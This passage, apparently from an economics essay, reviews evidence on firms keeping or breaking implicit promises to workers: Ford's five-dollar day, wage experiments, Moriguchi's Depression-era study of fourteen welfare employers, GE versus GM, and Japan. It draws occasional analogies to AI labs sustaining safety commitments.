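The remaining explanations for Ford's wage premium are effort and morale. A foreman remembered managers saying they wanted twice the work for twice the wages, and he and his colleagues sped up the lines. An idle man on an assembly line holds up everyone after him, so shirking and organized slowdowns had become far more damaging. That could justify a premium even though effort on the line is easy to monitor, which ought to make a premium less necessary. Raff and Summers suspect that Ford was partly buying peace by sharing profits with workers who could have disrupted the plant together.

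Raff (1988), in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, accepts that the new wage exceeded what Ford's workers could have earned elsewhere, but finds the various efficiency wage theories an implausible explanation for it. Taylor (2003), in *Did Henry Ford Mean to Pay Efficiency Wages?*, grants that the results mostly fit the theories but disputes that they reveal Ford's main motive. Economists thus agree more about what the raise did than about why Ford gave it, even with access to the company's archives. Outsiders have much less evidence about why an AI lab pays for safety research.

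The timing also fits the shirking model poorly. Ford doubled pay just as jobs were becoming scarcer, which should have lowered the wage needed to deter shirking. In the county around Detroit, the number of people receiving poor relief rose by about 70 percent in the year to June 1914. The assembly line might explain why Ford raised pay anyway, but if so, the damage a discontented workforce could do mattered more than the state of the labor market.

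### How the five-dollar day ended

Ford's workers formally kept their old wage and received a share of profits on top, provided they lived as the company thought they should. Investigators from its Sociological Department visited workers to check that they were sober, saved money and kept their homes clean. About 60 percent of workers qualified at first and 90 percent by 1916, according to *Fordist Applied Research in the Era of the Five-Dollar Day* (Loizides and Sonnad, 2004).

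The arrangement gave the company a lot of freedom. Managers insisted that the profit share was a gift, not payment for work, and called the plan an experiment that bound the company for only a year. But Loizides and Sonnad found in the company's papers that in April 1914 the head of the Sociological Department told his investigators to impress on people that the plan was permanent. Ford wanted workers to count on the money without being able to claim it, which makes the plan a very pure example of an implicit contract.

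Moriguchi dates the end of the plan to 1921. The company gave up profit sharing and the conditions attached to it, but kept nominal pay high. *Ford's Five-Dollar Day* (2014), an article from The Henry Ford museum by one of its curators, describes the Sociological Department as largely dissolved by 1921. Teaching American History's *Henry Ford's Five-Day Week* puts the daily minimum at $6 by then.

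The $6 minimum was worth a third less in real terms than the $5 minimum that had made Ford famous. On the price index that Raff and Summers use, prices had risen by almost 80 percent since 1914, so $6 bought about as much as $3.40 had then. That was still well above the old $2.34, but inflation had removed most of the gain without anyone announcing a pay cut.

Historians give several reasons for the change. Bates, in *Henry Ford and the Inkster Project*, argues that the company moved to cheaper ways of controlling its workers. Meyer (1981), in *The Five Dollar Day*, connects the end of Ford's paternalism with the world war, labor militancy and political repression. Turnover had also fallen by the early 1920s, and 1921 was a recession year. All this is compatible with the company having stopped paying for loyalty because loyalty became easier to get, or because it found it could frighten workers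 instead.

Ford's case is better evidence about granting a benefit than about withdrawing one, because the raise came on a single day, while the retreat took years in which prices, immigration and labor politics were all changing.

### Other workplaces

The Ford case involves one firm and one very large raise. Cappelli and Chauvin, in *An Interplant Test of the Efficiency Wage Hypothesis*, compared many plants within a single company, which removes some of the differences that make firms hard to compare. Plants with higher wage premiums dismissed workers for disciplinary reasons less often. These dismissals were also rarer where other jobs were harder to find locally.

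Both findings support the shirking model. Either a high wage or a weak labor market can deter shirking, so in a slump a firm could cut the wage premium and still get the same behavior. But the study compared plants that paid more with plants that paid less, so it does not show how workers would have reacted if a high-paying plant had cut its pay. Fewer dismissals also don't prove that the premium was profitable.

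In *Do Firms Pay Efficiency Wages?*, Campbell tested the theory by using a survey of American employers to estimate how wages affect quits and how turnover costs affect wages. His results mostly supported the theory. For example, fewer workers quit when they were more expensive to replace, as one would expect if firms try harder to keep such workers.

A more recent study of individual workers found more mixed results. Coviello, Deserranno and Persico (2022), in *Minimum Wage and Individual Worker Productivity*, followed sales staff at a large American retailer who were paid on commission, with a top-up if their earnings fell below the minimum wage. They compared stores on either side of borders where the minimum rose on one side only. After an increase, workers sold more and the company terminated fewer of them. But productivity fell where supervisors monitored less closely, presumably because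 the top-up weakened the incentive to sell. The retailer's profits also fell. Higher pay can therefore make people work harder without raising the employer's profits, and a profit-seeking firm would not have chosen this raise.

### Raising pay and cutting it

Temporary jobs are useful for testing gift exchange. Someone hired for a single day has no career at the firm to lose, so if extra pay makes him work harder, the reason is more likely to be goodwill than fear of being fired.

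In *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work*, Gneezy and List (2006) hired students to enter a library's books into a computer for $12 an hour. When they arrived, some learned that they would get $20 instead. The better-paid group entered about a quarter more books in the first 90 minutes, but after that there was no significant difference. In a second experiment, door-to-door fundraisers who received an unexpected raise from $10 to $20 an hour collected much more than the others before lunch, but not afterwards. The samples were small, but paying two thirds more for such a brief increase in output would not be a good investment for an employer.

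In field experiments reported in *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work* (DellaVigna, List and colleagues, 2022), unexpected gifts did not make people work faster, although they did make them more willing to do some extra work. So the gifts may have created real goodwill, but an employer who looked only at output per hour would have missed it.

Pay cuts had a stronger effect than raises in Kube, Maréchal and Puppe (2013), *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?* Temporary workers hired to catalog library books expected to earn €15 an hour, but some got €10 and others got €20. The cut reduced output by more than 20 percent, and the effect lasted throughout the job. The raise had no significant effect, even though the workers could have gone faster, since others cataloged considerably more when they received a bonus for it.

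This is the best evidence that withdrawing something can hurt more than granting it helped. But the employer paid a third less for a little over a fifth less work, so each book still cost roughly a sixth less in wages. A withdrawal can therefore provoke a large reaction from staff and still be profitable, at least if the slower pace doesn't matter and the employer doesn't need to hire the same people again.

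Permanent staff can respond to a pay cut by quitting instead of working less. In *Employee Responses to Compensation Changes*, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2021) studied a sales call center that changed its pay scheme, cutting the average affected worker's earnings by about 7 percent. Those who stayed worked much as before, but the most productive employees became considerably more likely to leave, while the less productive ones hardly reacted.

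The pay cuts did damage in different ways in the two studies, with library workers doing less and the call center losing its best people. The size of the cut may explain some of the difference, and so may the length of the job, since workers have little reason to quit a job that is about to end. The call center's managers could also measure each person's sales, which made it risky to work less. The call center is probably the closer comparison for a lab, because a lab's most valuable researchers have the most job offers. But these experiments took away only money. A researcher who joined a lab for its safety work might mind the end of that work more than a 7 percent pay cut, or might adjust to it surprisingly quickly.

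The evidence also conflicts on what happens in a slump. Cappelli and Chauvin's plant data suggest that a poor labor market partly substitutes for high pay, while Bewley's managers thought that cutting pay would be a mistake even in a recession. Both can be right, because a firm may gain too little from a generous policy in bad times to introduce one then, yet lose a good deal by abandoning one it already has.

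### What a slump does to a practice kept for the staff

Suppose jobs elsewhere become scarce for staff at the healthy firm from the earlier examples. They have fewer offers, so the value of pleasing them drops from $10 million a year to $6.5 million for the foreseeable future. The promise still costs $6 million, so the threshold rises from 0.6 to 6/6.5, or about 0.92. That is above the firm's discount factor of 0.9, so the firm breaks its promise. It does so because it has less need to keep its staff happy, even though its finances are as sound as before and no rival has done anything to it.

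The risk of damaging morale can be enough to make the firm keep its promise. If breaking it would anger employees enough to cost the firm $2 million at once, the threshold becomes (6 − 2)/(6.5 − 2), or about 0.89, which is just low enough for the firm to keep its word. Resentment has the same effect here as money already paid into a pension fund, except that the firm may be able to avoid the resentment but can't recover the pension money.

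Ford's retreat suggests that a firm can save money without provoking its staff by avoiding anything that looks like a cut. It can leave pay unchanged while prices rise, describe a benefit from the start as an experiment, or deny the benefit to new recruits, who never had it and so don't miss it. Similarly, an AI lab might keep its safety team at forty people while the rest of the company triples in size. Nobody would lose a job and there would be no announcement to protest against, but each safety researcher would have three times as many colleagues' work to check.

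Firms that foresee this asymmetry should also be slower to grant benefits. A young lab that expects lean years might avoid starting a practice that would later be painful to stop. In a slump, established labs might then keep practices that newcomers never adopt, even if both care equally about safety.

The effect of a shock also depends on whether it hits one lab or all of them. If one lab runs short of money while its rivals are still hiring, its staff can leave, so the lab still benefits from giving them what they want. If funding dries up across the industry, the same researchers have fewer places to go, and their employer risks less by disappointing them. A race between well-funded labs makes researchers scarcer, so a practice they insist on may become more worth keeping, even though each week spent on testing does more harm to a lab's competitive position.

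## Company records: fourteen welfare employers before and during the Depression

During the First World War, American employers were short of workers, and many began offering benefits to attract them and keep them content. In the recession that followed, workers were easy to find again and many firms dropped the benefits. The employers who became known for welfare capitalism in the 1920s had therefore already kept their benefits through one slump, but most of them broke at least some of their promises during the Depression.

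### What they offered and what it cost

A factory worker at a leading firm might get a pension, life insurance, sick pay, paid vacation, help buying a house and the chance to buy company shares on favorable terms. Most of these benefits grew with his years of service, and the firm could refuse them to anyone it thought disloyal or careless. Many of these firms also trained their workers and promoted from within.

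The benefits spread quickly among large employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveyed about 430 large workplaces in 1917 and again in 1926, many of them both times. The share with group insurance rose from 7 to 43 percent, and the share with paid vacations for factory workers from 4 to 31 percent. But most American plants offered much less. In a 1928 survey by the National Industrial Conference Board, an employers' association, only 28 percent of plants with more than 250 workers had a pension plan, and very few smaller ones did.

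Moriguchi's estimate of at least 200 firms, employing 15 percent of production workers, is a fairly cautious reading of such surveys. In her comparison of the United States and Japan, she puts the share at 15 to 20 percent. Both figures assume that the programs were clustered in the same firms. The surveys give only totals, and as far as she knows the original questionnaires have not survived.

Most employers spent little on welfare programs. Employers in the 1926 survey spent an average of $27 per worker a year, about 2 percent of wages, with a range of $14 to $120. Moriguchi estimates that a firm with a full set of the more common programs would have spent about 6 percent of payroll, or 12 percent with profit sharing and bonuses. The historian Sanford Jacoby concluded in 1985 that few companies spent enough to have much effect on their workers' loyalty or security. That seems right for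 the average firm, but the leading firms spent two or three times as much, on top of wages that were already above the average for their industry and region.

Employers deliberately kept these benefits revocable. The pension plan at International Harvester, a farm machinery maker, stated that it "shall not be held as creating a contract". Judges sided with employers, reasoning that the payments were gifts.

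### Why employers paid

Employers offered benefits partly to keep workers from leaving and partly to get more out of them while they stayed. A man with eight years' service who was building up a pension lost a lot by quitting. In return for steady work and good benefits, Kodak asked its employees to guard company secrets, accept new technology, trust their supervisors and keep away from unions, according to *Reckoning with Welfare Capitalism* (Jacoby, 1999).

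Scholars disagree about how much the desire to avoid unions motivated welfare employers. Jacoby traces welfare capitalism to an effort at the turn of the century to prevent both a mass labor movement and a welfare state that would regulate business. Moriguchi accepts that employers still wanted to avoid unions in the 1920s, but thinks the leading firms had come to care more about efficiency. Union membership fell by 14 percent between 1922 and 1928, and fewer factory workers left their jobs. Employers credited their programs for both trends. They may have been partly right, but nobody has established that.

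Some firms may simply have been well placed to sell their workers things that markets supplied badly, such as insurance and home loans. But a firm doing only that would have charged workers the full price or paid them lower wages to compensate, and the leading firms did neither. Their benefits were closer to an efficiency wage paid in kind.

Smith and Tennent (2024), in *The Employee Representation Plan Movement in the United States, 1913-1935*, argue that managers set up elected workers' councils partly to make big business look legitimate to people who didn't work for it. Of all the employers' motives, this one is closest to an AI lab's wish to keep governments friendly. It also gives an employer a reason to prefer arrangements that look good to outsiders, whether or not they help workers.

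### How Moriguchi compared the firms

Moriguchi assembled records on fourteen manufacturers from annual reports, employee magazines, benefit pamphlets, financial data and the results of later union elections. With these records it is possible to follow individual firms and see which kept their word, which surveys of hundreds of plants don't allow. Between them, the firms made cars, steel, tires, farm machinery, telephone and electrical equipment, chemicals, soap, oil, shoes, film and office machines.

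She deliberately chose firms that were well-known advocates of welfare capitalism and among the richest in their industries. Nine of them belonged at some point to a private committee that business leaders formed in 1919 to compare personnel policies. She reasoned that if any employers could keep their welfare promises through the Depression, these could. Their record is therefore probably better than that of welfare employers in general.

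Moriguchi noted which of 17 practices each firm had in 1929. Eight were benefits, such as pensions and paid vacations. Three concerned training, promotion from within and guaranteed employment. The other six were forms of internal enforcement: recreation programs, an employee magazine, a personnel department, a suggestion system, an employee representation plan (an elected workers' council that met with management) and a benefit fund. General Electric had 14 of the 17 practices and IBM had 4. Moriguchi graded each firm's internal enforcement by how many of the six it had and how long it had been running its main programs.

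She measured how severely the Depression hit each firm by the drop in its sales, profits and share price from peak to trough. Her grade for repudiation combines wage cuts, job cuts, cuts to welfare programs and a lack of emergency relief for workers.

### From shared work to layoffs

For more than a year after the 1929 crash, all fourteen firms held hourly wages and employment roughly steady. They shared out the work, so everyone worked fewer hours and few lost their jobs. Large employers also stopped hiring, moved people between departments and cut executives' salaries. International Harvester built machines that nobody had ordered yet. President Hoover's administration encouraged all this, and business leaders expected the slump to be short.

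By late 1931 industrial production was 30 percent below its 1929 level and bank failures had made credit scarce. Leading firms announced wage cuts that fall. By 1932 production was 60 percent below its peak, and seven of the fourteen firms cut their workforces by 50 to 80 percent. Many workers had accepted shorter hours on the understanding that they would keep their jobs, but then lost them.

Implicit contract theory predicts roughly this pattern when a shock lasts longer than firms expected. The pattern also means that the first year of a shock is a poor test of a promise. At the end of 1930, welfare capitalism would have looked very robust.

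Most of the fourteen gave cash loans, severance pay, unemployment benefits or other help to the people they dismissed or put on short time. Ford and General Motors gave none. Relief was rare outside this group. Only 18 of 224 manufacturing establishments in a 1932 government study paid severance.

### Which programs went

Stock ownership plans did worst. Eight of the fourteen firms had one in 1929, but by 1934 six had ended theirs and one had suspended it, leaving only Procter & Gamble's. Of ten housing loan programs, four had ended, one was suspended, Goodyear's continued, and the fate of the other four is unknown. Moriguchi writes that most profit-sharing plans ended too, but her firm-by-firm data show that only two of seven did. Another was suspended, two became less generous, Kodak's continued, and there is no information on the last.

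Pensions held up much better. Eleven firms had them, and none is known to have abolished them, though four made them less generous. Ten of the eleven firms with disability benefits in 1929 still paid them in 1934.

The Conference Board found a similar pattern in a broader survey of 233 establishments in 1934. About half had ended their stock plans, but only 7 percent of those with pensions and barely 1 percent of those with group life insurance had dropped them.

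Ending some of these plans was hardly a betrayal. Share prices at most of the firms had fallen by 70 to 95 percent, so presumably few workers wanted to buy more stock, and profit-sharing plans had little to distribute without profits. Workers were angrier about the savings they had already lost, particularly where the company had encouraged them to invest.

Cost doesn't explain the pattern very well. Companies in the same survey had dropped 49 percent of employee magazines, 38 percent of social and recreational programs and 18 percent of suggestion systems, all presumably much cheaper than pensions. Safety committees were also cheap, but companies had dropped only 3 percent of them. A safety committee could save the employer money by preventing accidents, whereas a magazine was mostly a way of talking to workers the firm no longer needed to attract.

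Magazines and suggestion systems were also supposed to help hold employers to their word. Few firms formally abolished their workers' councils, but many councils fell idle because managers preferred not to consult them about every cut. So a shock can weaken internal enforcement just when it would be most useful. This suggests that low cost won't protect a practice such as publishing safety reports if the readers stop mattering to the AI lab.

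By 1934, employers had also dropped 43 percent of paid vacation plans for factory workers, but only 8.5 percent of those for salaried employees. Moriguchi cites this unequal treatment as a reason why workers didn't believe that hard times had forced the cuts. Employers probably favored salaried employees because managers and engineers were harder to replace.

Even these figures overstate how well employers kept their programs. The 1934 survey covered mainly very large plants, and it counted a program as surviving even if the firm had suspended it for a while or cut the benefits. A program could also survive while many of its members lost their place in it, because under typical rules a worker laid off for more than six or twelve months lost his record of service and the benefits tied to it.

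### Three patterns

The table lists the firms from the most to the least repudiation, in the order in which Moriguchi ranks them.

| Firm | Internal enforcement | Fall in sales | Change in workforce | Repudiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | Low | 71% | −50% | High |
| Ford | Low | 79% | −72% | High |
| U.S. Steel | Low | 66% | −30% | High |
| Western Electric | Intermediate | 83% | −80% | Intermediate |
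| General Electric | High | 67% | −53% | Intermediate |
| Bethlehem Steel | High | 71% | −53% | Intermediate |
| International Harvester | High | 74% | −58% | Intermediate |
| Goodyear | High | 57% | −53% | Intermediate |
| Endicott Johnson | Low | 37% | Unknown | Intermediate |
| DuPont | High | Unknown | −20% | Low |
| Standard Oil of New Jersey | High | 49% | −20% | Low |
| Kodak | Intermediate | 25% | −24% | Low |
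| Procter & Gamble | High | 51% | −28% | Low |
| IBM | Low | 6% | +18% | Low |

Moriguchi finds three patterns. Procter & Gamble, DuPont, Standard Oil of New Jersey and Kodak had strong internal enforcement, went through a fairly mild Depression, and mostly kept their promises. General Electric, International Harvester, Bethlehem Steel and Goodyear had equally strong enforcement but were hit much harder. They dismissed about half of their workers and cut many programs, but made a considerable effort to help the people affected. General Motors, U.S. Steel and Ford were hit about as hard as the second group, had weak enforcement, and broke the most promises.

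By 1933 a quarter of American workers were unemployed, so almost any employer could have cut benefits without much fear that people would leave. If scarce labor had been the only reason for the programs, firms in the first group, such as Kodak and DuPont, should have dropped them as readily as General Motors did. They largely didn't, which suggests that a firm's own finances mattered a great deal, and that a solvent employer still saw some value in its reputation, or perhaps just in keeping its word.

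### When internal enforcement made a difference

Moriguchi also compares the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between internal enforcement and repudiation is only −0.14. Taken alone, that figure would suggest that magazines, councils and benefit funds did almost nothing to stop employers from breaking their promises.

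But the correlation mixes firms in very different situations. IBM had the weakest enforcement of the fourteen and broke the fewest promises, because businesses and government offices kept paying to rent its machines. International Harvester had the strongest enforcement but broke many promises after its sales fell by three quarters. The difference between the two reflects the Depression much more than enforcement. Leaving out IBM alone changes the correlation from −0.14 to −0.42.

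How hard the Depression hit a firm matters far more. Moriguchi does not print the correlation between severity and repudiation, but her rankings give 0.87. Isolating the effect of enforcement requires comparing firms that were hit about equally hard. Among the eight hit hardest, the correlation between enforcement and repudiation is −0.86. Among the six hit less hard, it is close to zero, although six firms are too few to support a firm conclusion. The difference fits the theory, in which enforcement changes the decision only for firms whose discount factor is near the threshold.

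All seven firms that Moriguchi grades high on enforcement had an employee representation plan in 1929, and none of the other seven did. Of the eight hard-hit firms, the four with a plan broke the fewest promises. If the four plans had been distributed among these eight firms at random, the chance of this split would be 1 in 70. Benefit funds don't separate the firms that kept their promises from those that broke them nearly as well. U.S. Steel had run one for 18 years and still ranks third for repudiation.

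The councils may not be the reason firms kept their promises. They could only advise, and managers who meant to keep their promises were presumably more willing to set one up. In that case, a council would be a sign of good intentions, or of a business that depended heavily on experienced workers, and might have had little effect of its own. Moriguchi considers a different objection, that firms in unstable industries avoided commitments they expected to break. She finds almost no correlation between enforcement and the severity of the Depression (0.15), which counts against that objection but doesn't rule out the simpler possibility that some managements were more committed from the start.

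A council or an independent reviewer can help an outsider predict what a firm will do, whether it causes good behavior or is only a sign of good intentions. But a government that required every employer to set up a council, or every AI lab to appoint an independent reviewer, would get better behavior only if the arrangement itself made firms behave better.

### How the workers responded

In the theory, workers punish a firm that breaks its word. American factory workers could do little at first because they had no other jobs to go to. The Wagner Act of 1935 gave them a way to respond by protecting unions and banning workers' councils sponsored by employers. Many councils then became independent local unions, and workers could vote for either these or the big industrial unions.

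Votes for independent unions roughly followed the employers' records. At a General Motors plant in 1938, 3 percent voted for one. At General Electric, Goodyear, International Harvester and Bethlehem Steel, which had broken some promises but offered relief, independent unions won between 26 and 44 percent. At DuPont they won 57 percent. The first union contracts at General Motors, Ford and U.S. Steel were long and explicit, with outside arbitrators to settle disputes, while those at Procter & Gamble and Standard Oil largely restated company policy.

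Across the fourteen firms, the change in labor relations correlates at 0.87 with repudiation and at 0.73 with the severity of the Depression. Workers may have responded more to what their employers did than to how badly business went, but with so few firms the difference between the correlations could easily be chance. Western Electric is an exception to the pattern, since it cut its workforce by 80 percent, more than any other firm, and its workers still kept the outside unions away.

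The punishment came years after the breach and depended on a new law. Managers deciding in 1931 whether to cancel a vacation plan could hardly have foreseen it, so it probably did little to restrain them.

### How much weight the study can bear

In an earlier draft, Moriguchi called the sample of fourteen firms too small for tests of statistical significance. Her three patterns cover only eleven of them. She leaves out Western Electric, Endicott Johnson and IBM, the last two because their data are too incomplete. She treats Kodak as a high-enforcement firm in the patterns but as an intermediate one in her ranking, and the earlier draft did not list it in the first group.

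The repudiation grade is also questionable because it includes job cuts, although by Moriguchi's own coding only Procter & Gamble and Kodak guaranteed employment in 1929. A company that loses three quarters of its sales will dismiss people whatever it has promised, so part of the 0.87 correlation between severity and repudiation comes from how repudiation is measured. Counting layoffs as a breach is still defensible, since employers had offered security in return for shorter hours.

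Combining several kinds of breach in one grade also involves judgment. U.S. Steel cut its workforce by 30 percent and Western Electric by 80 percent, but U.S. Steel's breach is graded as worse because it offered little relief, while Western Electric gave severance pay. Someone who thought losing a job was worse than losing a stock plan might reverse the two. Reversing them would have little effect on the split between firms with and without workers' councils, since neither firm had one.

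Wage figures are missing for half the firms, and the fate of many programs is unknown. At International Harvester, the share of programs discontinued or suspended could be anywhere from 17 to 50 percent. Moriguchi thinks her data understate the cuts because firms often made them quietly.

The figures given here come from Moriguchi's 2003 working paper, which she described as preliminary. The journal version, *Did American Welfare Capitalists Breach Their Implicit Contracts during the Great Depression?* (Moriguchi 2005), also uses fourteen firms and reports correlations in the same directions, with more repudiation where the Depression was worse and less where enforcement was stronger.

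There is good evidence that badly hit firms broke more promises, even allowing for the overlap in the measures. The evidence that internal enforcement helped is suggestive and rests mainly on eight companies.

### Was welfare capitalism bound to fail?

Historians were arguing about these programs long before anyone ranked the firms. Irving Bernstein (1960) thought that unions and the welfare state would have replaced the programs with or without a depression. *The Case for the Company Union* quotes his verdict that "actually little was gained" through workers' councils in the twenties, though he allowed that they opened the way to an education in industrial democracy. Stuart Brandes (1970) argued that workers never much appreciated the benefits, and that a system that left so much wealth and power with employers could not have lasted.

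David Brody (1980) took the opposite view, arguing that the programs were broad and substantial and might have prevailed if the slump had been less severe. Lizabeth Cohen (1990) stressed how disappointed workers were when employers failed to meet the hopes they had raised, which suggests that the workers had taken the promises seriously.

The fourteen firms give Brody some support, since most of the companies that the Depression affected only mildly kept their programs, and their workers stayed out of the industrial unions. Bernstein could reply that these firms were unusual. Moriguchi herself regards DuPont, Procter & Gamble and Standard Oil as exceptions, and thinks General Motors and U.S. Steel were more typical of large employers. A comparison within the United States also can't show what would have happened without the Depression, because every American firm faced the new unions and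 labor laws that the Depression helped bring about.

Other scholars doubt that welfare capitalism collapsed. David Fairris (1997) read the 1934 survey as showing that its basic structure remained "largely intact", which Moriguchi considers too generous, given how much the survey missed. Jacoby thinks the Depression and the New Deal seriously damaged the system, but that companies such as Kodak and Sears adapted it and carried it into the postwar decades. In 1948 fringe benefits averaged 23 percent of labor costs in American firms and reached 45 percent at large welfare employers like Kodak. Before Moriguchi tested the idea, Jacoby had also suggested that the firms whose programs survived would be those that had been hit less hard and had run their programs more wholeheartedly in the 1920s.

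Gospel (1999), in *Welfare Capitalism*, thinks Jacoby sometimes exaggerates how successful welfare capitalism was and how inevitable its survival was. Gospel argues that its future was far from assured for at least 25 years from the mid-1930s. His criticism is a useful caution about studying survivors such as Kodak, which in 1948 shows that a firm could keep such promises for decades, but not how many firms did.

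Jacoby also has doubts about the economic explanation. He accepts that generous employers got some of their money back through lower turnover and better discipline, but considers efficiency-wage theory too narrow. Employers had to persuade workers that a benefit was a fair gift and that the company deserved their loyalty more than their trade or class did. They spent heavily on that persuasion, and Jacoby thinks it mattered as much as the money.

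Jacoby also gives an example of employers who seem to have misjudged their own interests. In a depression, a firm that pays for pensions and unemployment benefits has higher costs than competitors that don't, so one might expect it to want a law making everyone pay. Peter Swenson, a critic of Jacoby's book, argued that this is why welfare employers supported social insurance in bad times. Jacoby replies that most American welfare employers opposed it out of hostility to the New Deal. Marion Folsom, a Kodak manager, accepted government pensions and unemployment insurance only in 1933, when he thought they were inevitable, and then worked to keep them small. Even his colleagues at Kodak were skeptical. Jacoby concludes that one can't safely infer a company's economic interests from what its managers say in public.

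## Comparisons: General Electric and General Motors, the United States and Japan

General Electric and General Motors were known as leading welfare employers in the 1920s, and the Depression hit them about equally hard. Sales fell 67 percent at GE and 71 percent at GM, and both companies' share prices dropped about 90 percent. Yet GM broke many more of its promises to factory workers. Moriguchi studied the two companies in detail to see whether internal enforcement could explain the difference.

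General Electric and General Motors stayed profitable throughout the Depression, and in 1931 and 1932 both paid out more in dividends than they earned. So when they cut workers' benefits, they were putting shareholders ahead of workers rather than responding to a desperate need for cash.

### What each company had set up

In 1929 GE spent about $120 per employee on welfare programs, or 6.4 percent of payroll, while GM spent $40, or 2 percent. These estimates, from Moriguchi, omit some items, including GM's large housing program, so the real gap may have been narrower. A GE factory worker could expect a pension, paid vacation, free life insurance and, after five years, a supplement worth 5 percent of his wages. GM offered factory workers neither pensions nor paid vacations, and its main benefit was a savings plan.

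The companies had reacted in opposite ways to the recession of 1921. GE tried to make its promises financially safer by setting up a pension reserve in 1922 and a pension trust in 1928, and by 1929 the trust held more than $12 million. GM, which lost $38 million in the recession, restricted its bonus plan to employees earning at least $5,000 a year, which excluded every factory worker, and halved its contributions to the savings plan. Ten years later, each company behaved much as it had after the 1921 recession.

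GE also let workers see and question what managers did. At its Erie plant, six joint committees, with equal numbers of workers and managers, dealt with matters such as wages, safety and education. The company posted the minutes on bulletin boards, and a worker picked for layoff could appeal to a committee. GE's joint committees handled 476 cases between 1919 and 1925 and settled 43 percent of them in the employee's favor, although management always had the final say. GM had no workers' council until 1933, and its head office had no director of industrial relations until 1934.

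### The order of cuts

For the first two years of the Depression, GE kept three quarters of its workforce while its sales fell by half. It shared the work among employees and kept wages and benefits unchanged. In 1930, after conferring with employee representatives, it started an unemployment fund that workers and management paid into equally and ran together.

GE then retreated, cutting wages by 10 percent, and by 1933 it had dismissed more than half its workers. It canceled paid vacations, stopped helping with mortgages and paid less interest on savings. It also suspended the 5 percent supplement for factory workers but kept it for salaried staff.

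GE left its pension plan unchanged. Much of the money was already in the trust, so canceling pensions would have saved the company relatively little, whereas vacation pay and the supplement came out of current revenue. The theory predicts this when a firm has paid for a promise in advance. But a fund did not always protect pensions. U.S. Steel, DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey also had benefit funds and still made their pensions less generous.

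The joint committees achieved less than the trust, and they did not prevent the layoffs or save the vacations. But GE made most of its changes after consulting workers, and the unemployment fund that came out of those talks paid out about $2 million a year from 1933 to 1936. GM consulted nobody and offered no company-wide relief. It dismissed a quarter of its workers in the first year and half by the end of 1932. It also quietly closed its stock purchase plan in 1930.

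GM's savings plan shows how a badly designed benefit can reward the employer for a breach. An employee could deposit up to $300 a year, and GM added 50 cents for every dollar to a fund that bought GM shares. The employee received his part of the fund after five years if he still worked at GM and had not withdrawn his savings. Otherwise GM got its contribution back. The plan was a very good deal for employees while the share price was rising fast, and by the end of the 1920s more than 70 percent of the workforce had joined.

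GM had promised a payout of at least half of what the employee had saved, but it dropped this guarantee in 1930, when its shares collapsed. Of the employees who took part in 1928, 82 percent got no benefit, because GM had laid them off or they had needed their savings early. GM suspended the plan in 1932 and revived it the next year with its own contribution cut to 25 cents on the dollar. In 1933 and 1935, forfeited benefits were so large that GM made a profit on the plan.

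GM's 71 percent fall in sales was reason enough for layoffs, and there is no evidence that it laid people off to collect forfeitures. But its incentives were the opposite of those GE's trust created. In the earlier numerical example, money paid in advance lowered the threshold discount factor from 0.6 to 0.5. If breaking the promise instead brings in an extra $1 million immediately, the threshold rises to 7/11, or about 0.64.

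### What happened afterwards

GE's welfare spending fell from $10 million in 1931 to $6 million in 1933, when the company had less than half its 1929 workforce. It restored the wage supplement in 1934 and paid vacations in 1935, and by the end of the decade it was spending more than before the Depression. GM's spending fell from over $9 million to an average of less than $2 million in 1933–36, or 0.7 percent of payroll. After 1935 its only remaining program for factory workers was group insurance. GM did not create a pension plan until 1940, and only salaried employees could join.

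Both companies ended up with unions, but on very different terms. At GE's largest plant, in Schenectady, an outside union beat the company-backed council by 5,111 votes to 4,033 in 1936, and GE then chose to recognize the union throughout the company. Their first contract, in 1938, was six pages long. The union had suggested turning an existing company booklet into a contract, and neither side used lawyers.

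GM workers occupied plants in Flint, Michigan, for six weeks in the winter of 1936–37 before the company recognized their union. Senate investigators found that GM had hired 14 detective agencies and spent more than $1 million on labor spying, strikebreaking and munitions since 1933. The union's first contract with GM set out a very detailed grievance procedure.

### Other explanations for the difference

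The mix of skills doesn't explain much of the difference between the two companies. About a quarter of production workers at each were skilled, and 55 to 60 percent were semiskilled. The companies also had similar amounts of capital per worker.

The cost of replacing those workers is a more promising explanation. Many of GE's factories made heavy equipment such as turbines, for which quality mattered more than volume, and did not use mass production. A study at its plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, found that a semiskilled worker could be more expensive to replace than a skilled one, because he had learned most of his job at GE. If GM's workers were easier to replace, it had less to gain from their loyalty and less reason to restrict its freedom to cut benefits. Moriguchi finds this plausible but has only anecdotal evidence for it. Another possibility is that GE's president, Gerard Swope, cared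 more about workers than Alfred Sloan did at GM.

If either explanation is right, GE's commitment partly produced the trust and the committees, and the same doubt applies to the fourteen-firm results. Even so, a pension fund set up when a company is doing well limits what its later managers can do when business is bad.

### The same promises in Japan

Moriguchi looks to Japan to see what might have happened to welfare capitalism in a milder slump. By the end of the 1920s, a few hundred Japanese plants had comprehensive programs, covering at most a fifth of production workers, much as in the United States. Some of the resemblance came from copying. Mitsubishi sent a researcher to America to study personnel policies, and a manager at Sumitomo modeled workers' councils on those at International Harvester and Standard Oil. Like their American counterparts, Japanese employers could legally change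 or withdraw the benefits at will.

Annual industrial production fell by half in the United States between 1929 and 1932. In Japan it fell by less than a tenth and recovered by 1933. This was still the worst recession Japan had known, and many firms cut pay and jobs.

Leading Japanese employers handled layoffs differently from GM. Many had plans that paid a departing worker a lump sum, which grew with his years of service and was larger if he left because business was bad. They now used these payments to persuade people to retire. Under a typical plan at a large plant, someone with 20 to 25 years' service would get well over a year's wages, including about 119 days' extra pay for leaving at the company's request.

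Government surveys of more than 5,000 factories suggest that many employers did pay. Among dismissed workers who got an allowance, the average payment rose from 42 days' wages in 1929 to 183 in 1931, when the law required only 14. But the share of dismissed workers who got anything fell from 72 to 60 percent. Moriguchi concludes that most firms with such plans honored them. That is reasonable, but the surveys also covered many factories that had never promised an allowance, so they measure kept promises only indirectly.

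Japanese employers also reduced the cost of their promises by making them to fewer people. They hired more workers as permanent "temporaries", who did similar work for lower pay and whom they could dismiss without notice or an allowance. A firm can thus have an excellent record of keeping its promises to regular staff while shifting the risk onto its other workers.

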